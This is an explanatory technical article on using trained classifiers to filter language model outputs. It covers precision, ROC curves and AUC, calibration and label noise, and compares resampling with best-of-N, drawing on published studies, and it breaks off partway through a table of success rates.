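# Filtering language model outputs with a trained classifier: accuracy, selectivity and failure

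## What is a classifier filter for language model outputs?

A classifier filter scores each text a language model produces and keeps only those that score high enough. Developers use one when a model's outputs are often but not always acceptable and there are too many for people to read.

*Generate, Filter, and Rank* (Challa, Upasani and colleagues, 2019) describes a weather assistant at Facebook whose sentences came from small text-generating systems. One of these systems produced "In Yushu, it's 1 degrees celsius and cloudy." A second network, trained to recognise ungrammatical sentences, gives a sentence with a mistake like "1 degrees" a low score, and the assistant discards it and tries another candidate. If every candidate fails, the assistant can show the figures on a card with a stock line such as "Here's your weather forecast".

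The generator is the system that writes the text. The criterion is the property an output must have to be worth keeping, in this case grammatical English. A trusted labeller decides whether each output meets the criterion. Outputs that do are good, and the rest are bad. The classifier gives each output a score, which is meant to be higher for good outputs than for bad ones. The filter consists of this score and a threshold. It accepts every output that scores at or above the threshold and rejects the rest.

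Users can change the threshold without retraining the classifier. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a software package in which one language model audits another, has an optional "realism filter" with a default minimum score of 0.6, which users can adjust.

### Building a filter

Building a classifier filter starts with labelling the generator's own outputs. Challa and colleagues took three sentences from each of four generators for every weather scenario in a held-out set, removed near-duplicates, and asked crowdworkers whether each sentence was grammatical. This gave them about 33,000 labelled sentences.

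They also tried training a classifier on an existing collection of essays by people learning English, which took less work because the errors were already marked. This classifier accepted 80% of the good weather sentences, but only 56.8% of the sentences it accepted were good. Picking sentences at random would have done as well, since 57.8% of the test sentences were good. The generators' most common mistakes, such as repeating "with" or dropping the word "degrees", matched none of the error categories in the students' essays.

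Next the developer trains the classifier, usually by fine-tuning a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. The developer adds an output layer that produces a single score, then adjusts the model's weights until the score predicts the human labels. West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) did this in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* to build a filter for commonsense statements. They used 10,000 labelled outputs, keeping a tenth for tuning and another tenth for testing. Challa and colleagues used a convolutional network, an older design. Where one class was rarer, they repeated its examples in the training data until the classes balanced. They left the test data unchanged, which matters because a test set should have the same mix of good and bad outputs that the filter will receive in use.

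The classifier then scores labelled outputs that were not used in its training, and the developer uses the results to pick a threshold. Challa and colleagues wanted users to see almost no ungrammatical sentences, so they required 98% of accepted sentences to be good, however many good sentences the filter rejected as a result. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) filtered injuries out of machine-written stories. They chose the strictest threshold at which human raters did not clearly prefer the unfiltered text.

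Once trained, the filter runs without human review. Ziegler and colleagues explain that a developer might pay people to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions in deployment.

### Counting the outcomes

An output is good or bad, and the filter accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are for the 2019 grammaticality filter on its 6,625 test sentences. Challa and colleagues published the row totals, the 98% figure and the share of good sentences accepted (72.8%). The other cells are approximate values calculated from these.

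| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2,788 | 1,041 | 3,829 |
| Bad | 57 | 2,739 | 2,796 |
| Total | 2,845 | 3,780 | 6,625 |

Five rates come out of this table.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, π | good outputs ÷ all outputs | 57.8% |
| True acceptance rate, T | good outputs accepted ÷ all good outputs | 72.8% |
| False acceptance rate, F | bad outputs accepted ÷ all bad outputs | 2.0% |
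| Acceptance rate, Tπ + F(1 − π) | accepted outputs ÷ all outputs | 42.9% |
| Precision, Tπ ÷ (Tπ + F(1 − π)) | good outputs accepted ÷ all accepted outputs | 98.0% |

The filter cut the share of bad sentences from 42% to 2%. In return it threw away 1,041 good ones, and more than a quarter of everything it rejected was fine. Challa and colleagues call this the fundamental trade-off of their approach. A lower threshold would have saved some of those sentences and let in more bad ones, because T and F rise together as the threshold falls. (Plotting one against the other gives the ROC curve, and the area under it, AUC-ROC, is the chance that a random good output outscores a random bad one.)

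The overall 72.8% also combines very different results for the four generators. At 98% precision for each generator, the filter accepted more than 95% of the good sentences from two of them, 25% from a third, and under 10% from the fourth, which reused human-written sentences with new details inserted. The precision formula partly explains the difference. About 69% of test sentences from the first two generators were good, compared with 36 or 37% from the others. To reach 98% precision at a base rate of 69%, a filter needs an F no higher than about 4.6% of its T. At 37%, the limit is about 1.2%, so the filter has to be much stricter and rejects more of the good sentences.

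Papers use different names for the two errors. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, use "false positive" for a bad output that gets through. Ziegler and colleagues trained their classifier to detect injuries, so their "positive" class is injurious text. They call an injurious sentence that gets through a "false negative", and their false positive rate of about 25% is the share of harmless sentences that the filter rejected.

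The meaning of precision also depends on which class is called positive. In *RARE* (2026), where a prompted language model screened items for a test set, "fail" is the positive class. The reported precision of one screening stage is 57.5%, which is the share of rejected items that deserved rejection. Of the 120 items that the model accepted in the same check, people judged 112 sound, so precision as defined in the table above was 93%. All figures from here on use the terms "true acceptance" and "false acceptance", which avoid this confusion because they refer to what the filter did.

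### What people use filters for

Many filters curate training data. A developer generates far more examples than the next model needs, filters them, and trains on what remains. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) describes generate-then-filter as the standard recipe for synthetic fine-tuning data. In that paper, a prompted reviewer cut 31,777 questions and answers on German law to 23,905, an acceptance rate of 75%. In *FineInstructions* (2026), a small judge model rates each generated instruction and answer from 1 to 5, and the filter keeps only those rated 4 or 5. Wrongly rejecting an example in this setting wastes little beyond the computation that produced it, at least while the generator can supply more like it.

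A deployed system has to answer the particular prompt it is given. It can draw outputs for that prompt until the filter accepts one, which is called resampling or rejection sampling. Ziegler and colleagues filtered their story generator this way and scored a prompt as a loss if 100 attempts produced nothing acceptable. Some prompts have no good output. In the weather data, none of the candidates was grammatical for about 12% of the scenarios, which is why the assistant needs its stock line.

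Filters also help to build test sets, where a flawed item can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. *RARE* states that losing some valid items is better than keeping flawed ones. In *PADMÉ* (2026), which concerns test data for automated evaluators, filtering with language model judges raised the share of synthetic labels that matched the human majority from 73.3% to 84.6%. This filter also discarded some sound data, since people agreed with the labels on 14 of the 36 pairs that the first judge rejected.

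*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), an older test set, used trained classifiers to select wrong sentence endings that would be hard for machines to spot. Zellers and colleagues trained classifiers to tell machine-written endings from human ones, replaced the machine-written endings that the classifiers caught easily, and repeated the process with new classifiers, keeping the endings the classifiers got wrong. People then removed any remaining endings that seemed realistic.

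The criterion can be hard to define. Anthropic used a realism classifier on machine-written audit scenarios. The classifier had to remove giveaways such as implausible user behaviour but keep the oddities that a given test required. The boundary between the two was not always clear, and the classifier sometimes rejected too much or too little.

### Ranking, and other kinds of checker

A filter evaluates each output separately, whereas ranking compares several outputs and keeps the best. Best-of-N, the simplest form of ranking, draws N outputs and returns the one with the highest score, even if all N are bad.

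When Challa and colleagues ranked the weather assistant's candidates with a simple language model and no filter, the top candidate was ungrammatical in 29.4% of scenarios. About 12% of scenarios had no grammatical candidate, so no ranker could have avoided those errors. In the other 17%, the ranker put an ungrammatical sentence above a grammatical one. Filtering the candidates before ranking them reduced the overall figure to 2.4%. The share of sentences that misreported the weather also fell, from 8.2% to 0.75%, although the filter was trained only to judge grammar. The team says the comparison covers every scenario in the dataset. If that includes the sentences used to train the filter, 2.4% somewhat understates the error rate on new sentences.

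Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the difference mathematically. A system that picks at random among accepted outputs can do no better than the filter's precision, however many outputs it draws. As N grows, best-of-N approaches the precision at the very top of the score range. Which is higher depends on how often the classifier's highest-scoring outputs are good, which Iyengar leaves as an empirical question. If a few convincing bad outputs get the top scores, best-of-N will select them when N is large.

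Trained classifiers are one of several kinds of checker. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A reward model is a network trained to score how desirable an output is, often using people's choices between pairs of outputs. Developers mostly use it to rank outputs or to train the generator. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model given the criterion as written instructions. Researchers often call all of these "verifiers", and Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between verifiers and rankers can be unclear.

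*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) classes trained classifiers as "discriminative" verifiers, which output a number, while "generative" verifiers write out a critique or a judgement. It describes discriminative verifiers as lightweight but narrow in domain. Much of their appeal is that they need less compute, and *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) favours them over generative verifiers under realistic computing budgets.

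A reward model or a judge's rating with a threshold also has a T and an F, so the arithmetic in the tables applies to it as it does to a trained classifier. The mistakes behind those rates can be quite different. A unit test accepts a bad program because it doesn't cover the input on which the program fails, whereas a classifier may accept a bad sentence because it resembles good ones from the training data.

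### Filtering as conditioning

Accepting and rejecting has a simple effect on the generator's probability distribution. For a prompt x, write p(y | x) for the probability that the generator produces the text y, and let a(x, y) be 1 if the filter accepts y and 0 if it rejects it. The texts that come through the filter then follow the distribution

q(y | x) = p(y | x) · a(x, y) ÷ Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of p(y | x) · a(x, y) over all possible texts. In words: multiply the generator's distribution by the accept-or-reject function, then rescale so that the probabilities again add up to one. In probability theory this is conditioning, here on the event that the filter accepts. West and colleagues describe their commonsense filter with the same product. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, point out that Z(x) is just the acceptance rate for that prompt.

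Suppose a generator has three possible answers, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the filter rejects the most likely one. Z is then 0.5, and the remaining answers have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, which is still a ratio of three to two. A filter never adds a text that the generator could not have written, and it doesn't change the relative odds of the texts it accepts. Best-of-N does change those odds, because it favours texts with higher scores.

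Kruszewski and colleagues add that q is the closest distribution to the original among all those that contain only accepted texts, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. For a filter, this divergence is −log Z(x), so a lower acceptance rate means the filtered distribution is further from the original.

Kruszewski and colleagues consider a checker that accepts exactly the correct answers, so q contains every good output and nothing else. Filtering with a trained classifier instead conditions on the classifier accepting the output. When the weather sentences are treated as one pool, each accepted sentence's share is about 2.3 times as large after filtering as before. The accepted sentences include 57 bad ones, and filtering removes the 1,041 good sentences that scored below the threshold.

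## What do accuracy and AUC-ROC say about a filter?

Accuracy is the share of outputs that a filter classifies correctly, by accepting good ones or rejecting bad ones. It equals Tπ + (1 − F)(1 − π). The weather assistant's grammaticality filter has an accuracy of about 83%. AUC-ROC measures how well a classifier's scores rank good outputs above bad ones, regardless of the threshold. A filter can have high accuracy or a high AUC-ROC and still be of little use, and accuracy can be low for a filter that works well.

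### Accuracy when one class is rare

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 outputs and 50 of them are bad. Accepting everything gives an accuracy of 95%. A filter with T = 0.9 and F = 0.2 accepts 855 of the 950 good outputs and 10 of the 50 bad ones. It classifies 855 + 40 = 895 outputs correctly, so its accuracy is 89.5%, lower than with no filter. Yet precision rises from 95% to 98.8%, so the share of bad outputs among those accepted falls from 5% to about 1.2%.

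Accuracy drops because it weights both kinds of error equally, and the filter rejects 95 good outputs while catching 40 bad ones. The filter is still worth using if letting a bad output through does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as losing a good one. Losing a good output does very little harm when the generator can write another. If instead only 50 of the 1,000 outputs were good, a filter that rejected everything would be 95% accurate but would let no good outputs through.

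An older experiment shows how far accuracy and usefulness can diverge. Culkin, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Paraphrastic Augmentation with Discriminative Span Alignment*, used a paraphrasing model to expand FrameNet, a hand-built database of sentences in which a marked word evokes a type of situation, as "sold" evokes a sale. A paraphrase was good if its marked word still evoked the same situation. They trained two small neural networks as filters, one weighted towards precision and the other towards keeping good paraphrases. Their published percentages work out to these counts on the 470 test paraphrases:

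| | No filter | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good paraphrases accepted | 365 | 354 | 57 |
| Bad paraphrases accepted | 105 | 82 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 77.7% | 80.2% | 33.8% |
| Precision | 77.7% | 81.2% | 95.0% |

The strict filter has by far the lowest accuracy because it rejects 308 good paraphrases, but it is the best choice when the goal is a small, clean dataset. The lenient filter is the most accurate of the three options, but it lets through 78% of the bad paraphrases.

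Prompted judges can look better than they are for the same reason. Iyengar reports results for eight judges that checked answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. On average, the judges accept 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. Roughly 78% of the answers are correct, so the judges' average accuracy is about 83%, even though they miss about half of the errors.

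Some papers report balanced accuracy, the average of T and 1 − F, which removes the effect of the base rate. It is 85% for the filter in the first example and 50% for one that accepts everything. Like ordinary accuracy, it measures performance at only one threshold.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

The ROC curve plots T (vertical axis) against F (horizontal axis) at every threshold. When the threshold is above all the scores, the filter accepts nothing and the curve is at (0, 0). As the threshold falls, the curve steps up each time the filter accepts another good output and right each time it accepts another bad one. It ends at (1, 1), where the filter accepts everything. Scores that carry no information give, on average, a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 beneath it. Perfect scores give a curve that goes straight up to (0, 1) and then across, with an area of 1.

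If a classifier gives three good outputs scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two bad ones scores of 0.8 and 0.3, the ROC curve rises from (0, 0) to (0, 1/3), moves right to (1/2, 1/3), rises to (1/2, 1) and moves right to (1, 1). The area under it is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1 = 2/3. The good output has the higher score in four of the six possible pairs of a good and a bad output, which is also 2/3.

The area under the ROC curve equals the chance that a random good output scores higher than a random bad one, with a tie counted as half. Each step to the right on the curve stands for one bad output, and the curve's height at that step is the share of good outputs that score higher than that output. Averaging these heights over all the bad outputs gives both the area and the chance.

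T and F are each calculated within one class, so the curve stays the same when good outputs become rarer, as long as the distribution of scores within each class doesn't change. This makes AUC-ROC convenient for comparing classifiers tested on different mixtures, and a rare class doesn't inflate it. It also means AUC-ROC alone doesn't determine precision. The filter with T = 0.9 and F = 0.2 has a precision of 98.8% when 95% of outputs are good, but 19% when only 5% are good.

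### Two filters with the same AUC

AUC-ROC averages over all thresholds, but a filter uses only one. Consider two classifiers that both have an AUC of 0.8:

- Classifier A's curve runs straight from (0, 0.6) to (1, 1). Sixty per cent of the good outputs score above every bad output, and the scores of the rest don't separate them from the bad ones.
- Classifier B's curve rises straight from (0, 0) to (0.4, 1) and then stays flat. Sixty per cent of the bad outputs score below every good output, and the rest have the same spread of scores as the good ones.

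Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs are good, a base rate of 0.2. With a strict threshold, A accepts 120 outputs, all of them good. B can reject 480 bad outputs without rejecting any good ones, which leaves 200 good and 320 bad, a precision of 38.5%. This is B's highest possible precision, because a stricter threshold rejects the remaining good and bad outputs in equal proportion.

In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that for a given prompt, the share of good outputs returned by resampling at any threshold, or by best-of-N for any N, depends only on the base rate and the ROC curve. A strict filter depends on the bottom-left corner of the curve, where the slope sets the precision that the filter can approach. The rest of the curve is a poor guide to this corner. On one grade-school mathematics question, they compared verifiers that improved a small model's answers by similar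 amounts at lenient thresholds but gave different results at strict ones.

B is the better choice for discarding obvious failures without losing good outputs. If 950 of 1,000 outputs are good, B can remove 30 of the 50 bad ones and keep every good one, raising precision from 95% to 97.9%. A cannot remove any bad outputs without also rejecting good ones, but it would suit someone who needs a small, clean dataset.

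### Average precision, fixed acceptance rates and calibration

Other measures separate the two classifiers. Average precision is calculated by sorting the outputs from highest score to lowest, finding the precision at each good output in the list, and averaging. It answers the question of how clean the accepted set stays as the filter loosens to take in all the good outputs. Precision at a fixed acceptance rate answers a narrower question: if the developer keeps the top tenth of the outputs, how many of those are good? These are the results for A and B at a base rate of 0.2:

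| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC-ROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average precision | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Precision when accepting 10% | 100% | 38.5% |
| Precision when accepting 52% | 30.1% | 38.5% |

Precision at a fixed acceptance rate is the easiest of these measures to plan with. A developer who can generate 100,000 examples and needs 10,000 should look at the row for 10%. If the same developer needs 52,000, B is the better choice.

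Average precision depends on the base rate, and random scores have an average precision about equal to it. At a base rate of 0.95, average precision is 0.99 for A, 0.98 for B and 0.95 for random scores, so A and B barely differ on this measure. The developer can instead treat the bad outputs as the ones to find and sort from the lowest score upwards. Average precision is then 0.12 for A and 0.65 for B, because B can pick out obvious failures.

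A classifier's scores are calibrated if about 80% of the outputs that score near 0.8 are good, and likewise for every other value. Developers can then read a score as the probability that an output is good, and estimate the precision of an accepted batch by averaging its scores. None of the measures in the table tests calibration. Squaring every score, for example, would turn 0.8 into 0.64 and ruin the calibration, but the outputs would stay in the same order, so the ROC curve wouldn't change. Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful filter. A classifier that gives every output a score equal to the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to separate good outputs from bad ones.

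Calibration can also fail when only the base rate changes. Suppose half of a generator's outputs are good, and 80% of the outputs scoring 0.8 are good, which is odds of four to one. If the base rate falls to 0.2 and the scores within each class keep the same distribution, the AUC doesn't change, but the odds at that score fall to one to one, so only half of the outputs scoring 0.8 are good.

### Scores pooled over many prompts

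Test sets usually contain outputs for many prompts. A single AUC calculated over all of them mixes the classifier's ability to tell good outputs from bad ones for the same prompt with its ability to tell easy prompts from hard ones.

Suppose 90% of outputs for an easy prompt are good and 10% of outputs for a hard prompt are good, with equal numbers of outputs for each. A classifier scores each output by its prompt alone, giving 0.9 for the easy prompt and 0.1 for the hard one. A random good output comes from the easy prompt 90% of the time, and a random bad output comes from the hard prompt 90% of the time. The good output therefore scores higher in 81% of pairs and ties in another 18%. Ties count as half, so the pooled AUC is 0.90. Within each prompt, every comparison is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5.

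Such a classifier is somewhat useful for curating training data. Accepting only the outputs for the easy prompt raises precision from 50% to 90%, though it discards every output for the hard prompt. The classifier is useless for resampling, because all the candidates answer the same prompt and get the same score.

Iyengar measured this effect on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The data contain 22 attempted patches for each of 492 issues. A language model acted as the verifier and scored each patch by estimating the probability that it was correct, without running it. An issue's average score had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of its patches that worked. The verifier's AUC was 0.79 when all the patches were pooled and 0.75 when patches were compared only with others for the same issue.

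The verifier therefore kept most of its ability within issues, but pooling still led to worse decisions. Iyengar used estimates of T and F to choose a threshold for different numbers of attempts. With a single T and a distribution of F estimated separately from difficulty, the chosen thresholds led to 2.36 percentage points fewer issues being solved, on average, than the best thresholds in hindsight. Letting both rates vary with issue difficulty reduced the gap to 0.33 points.

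Pooled acceptance rates can mislead in the same way. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Iyengar compared accepting an answer on one prompted judge's vote with requiring a majority of nine votes. With 64 candidate answers per question, the extra votes raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points. The gain predicted from pooled rates was 10.0 points, which was too high because the judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty.

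A developer can avoid the problem by calculating the AUC separately for each prompt and averaging the results. The developer has to leave out prompts whose outputs are all good or all bad, since there are no pairs of good and bad outputs to compare.

### Errors in the labels

All of these measures compare the filter with human labels, and some labels are wrong. Culkin and colleagues checked theirs by mixing in FrameNet sentences whose correct labels they knew. Three annotators rated each sentence. By their average rating, 95.26% of the sentences that should have passed did pass, and so did 6.57% of those that should have failed.

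These labels are fairly reliable, but they would be inadequate for a rare class. If 50 of 1,000 outputs were bad, annotators with the same error rates would correctly label about 47 of them as bad and wrongly label about 45 good outputs as bad, so nearly half of the "bad" labels would be mistakes. A perfect filter, which accepts every good output and no bad ones, would seem to accept 49% of the bad outputs. If the annotators' mistakes are unrelated to the scores, a perfect ranking would have a measured AUC of only about 0.75. With equal numbers of good and bad outputs, the measured AUC would be about 0.94.

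Apart from sampling error, even a perfect filter's measured precision could not exceed 95.26%. Culkin and colleagues' strict filter scored 95.0%, which they note is roughly the rate at which people accepted the known good sentences. Their labels therefore could not have shown whether a better filter was possible.

Label errors also affect training, since the classifier learns to predict labels. Random errors make the boundary between the classes harder to learn, though a larger training set can partly make up for that. Consistent errors are worse, because if annotators always overlook a certain kind of flaw, the classifier learns to accept it, and a test set labelled by the same people won't reveal the problem.

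Rare bad outputs may be particularly hard to label. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, tested how well prompted judges and crowdworkers could pick out low-quality texts, which have become rarer as language models have improved. The task was difficult for both groups, although the models did better overall. Panels of cheaper models agreed less with the developers' careful judgements than panels of frontier models did. A team that labels its data with crowdworkers or a cheap judge could therefore train and test its filter on poor labels for the outputs it most wants to catch.

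### When experts disagree

For some criteria, experts often disagree about which outputs are good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether prompted language models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. When two researchers compared proposals for the same prompt, their initial preferences matched only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

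The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher was strongly confident in a revised preference, researchers outside the discussion agreed with it 68% of the time. Recordings of the discussions show that 17% of the disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, which a second reading can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about how well a technique would work, and 21% from different views of what makes research valuable. More careful labelling won't remove these last two kinds of disagreement, so a classifier trained on such labels partly learns the labellers' opinions.

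For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The other models were within the range expected from guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, even though Baig and colleagues place both at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. Each model's result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

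Fable 5 also scored proposals one at a time, as a filter would. In pairs chosen for having a clear winner, it gave the preferred proposal the higher score 58% of the time, which is the same kind of measure as an AUC of 0.58.

As with the software patches, the overall figure hides a difference between prompts. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. Its overall accuracy was 60%, so it must have agreed with the label on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. The models tended to favour the proposal that answered the prompt more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Removing the prompt improved their results on same-prompt pairs by 17 percentage points. Eighteen pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but best-of-N requires choosing among candidates for the same prompt.

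The 77% figure is a comparison with people, not an upper limit. Two people who judge independently and are each right about 87% of the time will agree about 77% of the time. A perfect judge would then match one person's labels about 87% of the time. This calculation assumes that each pair has a right answer, which the disagreements over research values give reason to doubt. People might also do better with more time. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

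## What does a stricter filter gain, and what does it cost?

Raising a filter's threshold usually improves the outputs it accepts, but the generator has to produce more outputs for each one accepted. Two formulas give the size of each effect.

### Precision and the number of draws

For a single prompt, the share of accepted outputs that are good is, as before,

precision = Tπ ÷ (Tπ + F(1 − π)).

The bottom of this fraction is the acceptance rate. In resampling, each draw has this chance of ending the search, so the average number of draws is

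draws per accepted output = 1 ÷ (Tπ + F(1 − π)).

According to Dorner and colleagues, precision equals the number of draws multiplied by π and by T. A stricter threshold lowers T, so precision rises only if the number of draws grows faster than T shrinks.

The table below shows both quantities for a hypothetical classifier at a base rate of 30%. On the classifier's ROC curve, straight lines connect the points for neighbouring rows, and another connects the last row's point to the origin.

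| T | F | Precision | Draws per accepted output | Precision gained per extra draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30.0% | 1.0 | |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 57.6% | 2.0 | 27 points |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 77.4% | 3.2 | 16 points |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 83.7% | 4.7 | 4.4 points |
| 0.30 | 0.02 | 86.5% | 9.6 | 0.6 points |
| 0.03 | 0.002 | 86.5% | 96 | 0 |

The lowest scores belong almost entirely to bad outputs, so the filter in the second row rejects 70% of the bad outputs and only 5% of the good ones. Between the last two rows, T and F both fall to a tenth of their previous values, so the system draws ten times as many outputs and precision does not change.

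A developer who applies a stricter filter to a fixed pool is left with fewer outputs instead. From 10,000 outputs, the filter with T = 0.8 keeps 2,400 good ones and 700 bad ones, while the filter with T = 0.3 keeps 900 good and 140 bad.

The number of draws also varies a lot around its average. With an average of 9.6, about 6% of searches would still have found nothing acceptable after 25 draws. Differences between prompts add to this variation. If the filter accepts 50% of outputs for one prompt and 2% for another, the searches take 2 and 50 draws on average, or 26 across the two prompts. Estimating the average from the pooled acceptance rate of 26% would give only about four draws.

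### The limit on precision

The precision formula is simpler as odds. Among accepted outputs, the ratio of good to bad is

(T ÷ F) × (π ÷ (1 − π)).

The filter multiplies the generator's odds by T/F. In the example, a T/F of 8 turns odds of 3 to 7 into 24 to 7, which is the 77.4% in the table.

On the ROC plot, T/F is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the filter's position on the curve. As the threshold rises, that position moves towards the origin, and T/F approaches the slope of the curve there. Dorner and colleagues prove that precision then approaches

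mπ ÷ (mπ + 1 − π),

where m is the slope at the origin. The invented classifier has m = 15, so its precision can't exceed 86.5% at this base rate. Reaching 99% would take a slope of 231, or 1,881 if only 5% of the generator's outputs were good.

The limit disappears if some good outputs score higher than every bad one. A strict enough threshold then gives perfect precision after a finite number of draws. The curve in this case starts partway up the vertical axis, as it did for one of the two equal-AUC classifiers in the previous section.

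A stricter threshold can also lower precision. Raising the threshold slightly removes the outputs that scored just above the old one, and precision falls if those outputs are good more often than the accepted outputs as a whole. This never happens when the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right, because outputs with higher scores are then at least as likely to be good. A few bad outputs with flaws that the classifier scores highly can break this pattern at the very top of the score range.

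Dorner and colleagues suggest that generators trained with reinforcement learning may have the same limit as resampling. They consider a reward of 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one, with a penalty for moving away from the original generator. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the best possible policy approaches the distribution that resampling produces.

Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Verification via Optimal Transport*, also account for the generator's coverage, which is roughly how well its outputs include those an ideal system would give. They too find a saturation regime, in which the shortfall from the ideal stops shrinking and no longer depends on coverage.

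### Resampling compared with best-of-N

Best-of-N always uses N draws, while the number of draws in resampling varies by chance. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the ROC curve is concave, resampling with an average of N draws is at least as accurate as best-of-N.

The case of two draws is easy to check. Going from one draw to best-of-2 raises the share of good outputs by π(1 − π)(2A − 1), where A is the AUC for that prompt. The invented classifier has an AUC of 0.91, so best-of-2 adds 17 percentage points to the base rate of 30%. Resampling with an average of two draws adds 27. The rest of the comparison, calculated from the same curve, looks like this:

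| Average draws | Good outputs, resampling | Good outputs, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.0% | 47.2% |
| 3 | 73.7% | 58.4% |
| 5 | 83.9% | 71.3% |
| 10 | 86.5% | 82.2% |
| 20 | 86.5% | 85.8% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 86.5% |

Best-of-N keeps drawing after a high-scoring output has appeared, and it returns a low-scoring one if every output in the batch scores low. Resampling stops as soon as an output scores high enough, which leaves more draws for searches that take longer. With enough draws this advantage vanishes, because both methods return only outputs from the very top of the score range. Dorner and colleagues prove that the two methods approach the same limit.

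Resampling has practical drawbacks that these figures leave out. A developer can control its budget only indirectly, through the threshold, and resampling is hard to run in parallel. Best-of-N can draw all its candidates at once, which may matter more to a waiting user than total computation.

### Why small tests don't predict large budgets

Tests with a lenient filter measure only the top-right part of the ROC curve, which poorly predicts performance in the bottom-left corner, where a strict filter operates.

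Suppose a developer has tested the invented classifier only down to T = 0.6 and F = 0.05, where precision is 83.7% and an accepted output takes 4.7 draws. The untested part of the curve could run straight to the origin, in which case precision would never improve. It could instead continue left at its previous slope of 4 and meet the vertical axis at T = 0.4. Then 40% of the good outputs would score above every bad one, and precision would reach 100% at 8.3 draws. Both curves are concave and fit the developer's measurements. If the curve need not be concave, precision could also fall to zero.

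Dorner and colleagues prove that this problem is general, and that best-of-N has it too. However well a developer knows the results up to some number of draws, they don't rule out eventual perfection or, unless the curve is known to be concave, eventual failure.

Tests of the theory used Qwen3 and Llama models, both as generators and as prompted judges. The questions came from MATH-500 and from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Each judge reasoned about an answer in writing and then scored it from 0 to 10. Most tests used the average of five such scores.

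For a handful of GSM8K questions, they generated 1,000 answers each, estimated the judges' ROC curves, and compared the predicted accuracy with simulations of resampling and best-of-N. On the question from the previous section, the judges' best-of-N results were also almost identical up to N = 3, then diverged. On another question, with Llama-3.2-3B as the generator, the predictions were within one percentage point of the simulated results. Resampling was consistently more accurate than best-of-N on that question, even though one judge's curve was not fully concave.

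The close match is stronger evidence for the formulas than for anyone's ability to forecast, because the same 1,000 answers were used for both the curves and the simulations. The strict end of a curve is hard to estimate from so few answers. If 700 of the 1,000 are wrong, an F of 0.002 means that the filter accepted only one or two wrong answers.

Dorner and colleagues also ran resampling and best-of-N on the full test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B generating answers and Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-32B judging them. They capped resampling at 25 draws and counted a question as wrong if the judge accepted none of them. Resampling did better at small budgets on both datasets, but best-of-N caught up at larger ones. On GSM8K, the two judges performed equally well at small budgets, and a noticeable gap opened as the budget grew, so someone who tested only small budgets would have had no reason to prefer either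 judge.

### Success within a fixed number of attempts

Real systems stop after some number of attempts. Iyengar gives the chance that a system returns a good output for a prompt within N attempts, counting it as a failure if the filter accepts nothing:

S = (a ÷ s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

Here a = Tπ is the chance that a single draw is both good and accepted, and s is the acceptance rate. The first factor is the precision, and the second is the chance that the filter accepts at least one of the N outputs.

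With π = 0.3, T = 0.8 and F = 0.1, a is 0.24 and s is 0.31. Success is 24% with one attempt, 65% with five and 77% with twenty. By twenty attempts the generator has written at least one good output 99.9% of the time, so almost all remaining failures are bad outputs that the filter accepted. Further attempts won't help, because success can't exceed the precision of 77.4%.

With a single attempt, the filter lowers the success rate from 30% to 24%, because it rejects a fifth of the successful outputs and there is no second attempt to replace them. The best threshold therefore depends on how many attempts the system can make. This table applies the formula to four of the invented classifier's thresholds, with the best result for each number of attempts in bold.

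| Attempts | No filter | T = 0.95, F = 0.30 | T = 0.80, F = 0.10 | T = 0.60, F = 0.05 | T = 0.30, F = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **30.0%** | 28.5% | 24.0% | 18.0% | 9.0% |
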